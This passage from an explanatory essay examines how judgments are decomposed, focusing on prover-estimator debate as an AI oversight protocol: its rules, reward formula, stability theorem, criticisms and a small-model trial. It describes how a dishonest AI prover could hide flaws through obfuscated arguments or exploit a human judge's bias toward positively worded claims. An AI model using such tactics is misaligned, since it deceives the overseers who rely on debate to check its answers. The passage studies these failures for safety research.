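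Later research also supports the use of structure. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the common selection methods, structured interviews have the highest average validity, meaning correlation with later job performance. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists the team's figures as 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, so interview ratings explain about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance, respectively. The figures differ considerably between settings.

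This supports structured judgment but doesn't test the protocol. Interviewers see many candidates for similar jobs and can learn which questions predict success, whereas a board may make only a few large acquisitions. The article describes a venture capital firm whose staff believed the protocol had improved several investments, but says that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". There still seems to be no direct trial of the whole protocol.

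The designers also advise against fixed weights, partly because executives dislike them and partly because criteria can interact. Following that advice may reduce accuracy somewhat. Neumann et al. (2021) cite research in which combining information with a rule, instead of in one's head, improved predictions of human performance by as much as 50%. But a rule applies the decomposer's weights every time, without a final discussion in which the board could notice that the list missed something.

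*The Mediating Assessments Protocol* gives reducing noise, or unwanted variation between judgments, as a primary aim. Reducing noise mainly lowers σ in the formula for several decomposers. If everyone works from one list that omits test awareness, b stays the same and the ratings may agree more closely than before.

### Prover-estimator debate

The remedies so far are meant for a decomposer that is careless or biased, but an AI system might split a question badly on purpose. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a training game for that case in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

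Earlier forms of debate have a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. At least one of these subclaims must be false, but neither debater can find out which. An opponent who has to pick the false one will usually lose, despite knowing that the main claim is wrong.

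In the new protocol, the AI system that makes the claim also decomposes it. This system is called the prover, and its opponent is the estimator. They play as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
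4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that as the new claim.
5. In the last round, a human judges a claim that is small enough to check directly.

The estimator only has to express the right amount of doubt, which it can do without finding the flaw. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, it can give each a 90% chance of being true while giving a 0% chance that all ten are true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is off by only ten points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

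The payoffs reward the prover for catching the estimator in an inconsistency. In round k, the prover receives the following amount and the estimator loses it:

```
reward = r^k × a × (m − p)
```

p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and a is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities, and m is 1 if they make the claim true and 0 otherwise. In the last round, m is the human's verdict. For example, if the estimator first gave a claim 80% and its new probabilities imply 50%, a prover who said "too high" can expect 0.3 × r^k. Rounds are numbered down to k = 0 and r is usually below 1, so later rounds carry larger rewards, and an estimator that lies early loses more when it is caught. The prover also gets a small initial reward, which is larger on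 average when the estimator rates its answer as probably right.

### Stability and what the theorem guarantees

An honest prover can win reliably only if its argument is stable. Suppose each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if the probability that these errors change the answer to the claim is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. This ρ is unrelated to the correlation between decomposers. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

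If a claim needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, and they are, ρ is 100. Even if each subclaim fails only 1% of the time, the claim could fail every time, because each failure could happen on a different occasion. A claim that most studies support a drug is much more stable. If two thirds of the studies are favourable, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to bring the share down to half, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

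For a debate with d rounds of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its splits are ρ-stable, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. The estimator may need more computation than the prover, but the theorem bounds how much.

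Soundness doesn't depend on stability or on easy subclaims, so a dishonest prover can't expect to gain by choosing an unstable split or hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. However, honest provers whose only arguments are unstable also lose. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a misleading split can still win a particular debate.

The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion when q is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is small. They also corrected an earlier version of the theorem, which used an incorrect definition of stability based on conditional probabilities.

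The proof's most important assumption for framing bias is that a fixed rule turns correct subanswers into the correct answer, which sets the remaining error in the error formula to zero. That is reasonable for checking the steps of a computation, but no such rule exists for "Is this model safe to release?" If split A's rule says that three passes mean "safe", an estimator whose answer expresses doubt about the model's safety, but which accepts all three subanswers, will look inconsistent and lose. The theorem covers lists that are hard to check but doesn't help when a list leaves out something important.

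The human judge is another weak point. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Charlie Steiner asks what happens if people systematically find positively worded claims more probable. The prover writes and picks the subclaims, so it could exploit this bias. Irving agrees that systematic human bias is a big issue and could make the result unsafe even if the judge examined every branch. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* similarly lists "good human input" as a separate requirement.

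Irving also says that the protection fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model that knows things the estimator doesn't. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, admires the technical work but doesn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether the problem affects decomposition. It was always possible to stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thinks the hard part is recognising the honest arguments among them, and the protocol does this only for the stable ones.

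### A first test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models. The prover and estimator started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the researchers also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. The two models debated answers to reading-comprehension questions, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

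Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter models, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the second wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the original passage.

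Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because incentives that work in theory don't necessarily produce a signal that models can learn from. But their experiment can't really distinguish this explanation from too little training. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it got about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations and hardly changed from the original model. Their rewards also differed from those in the theorem. For instance, they trained the estimator directly on the accuracy of its probabilities instead of making it lose whatever the prover gained.

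The debates were short and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test resistance to obfuscation. It did show a more basic problem. A prover has to write subclaims that are relevant to the main claim before anyone can reward it for choosing them honestly. Guan and Hou suggest measuring how well subclaims fit their parent claim before training, and perhaps limiting the prover to a few fixed types of subclaim, such as quoting evidence or pointing out a contradiction. Fixed types would make subclaims easier to check, but whoever chose them would also decide what kinds of argument the prover could make.
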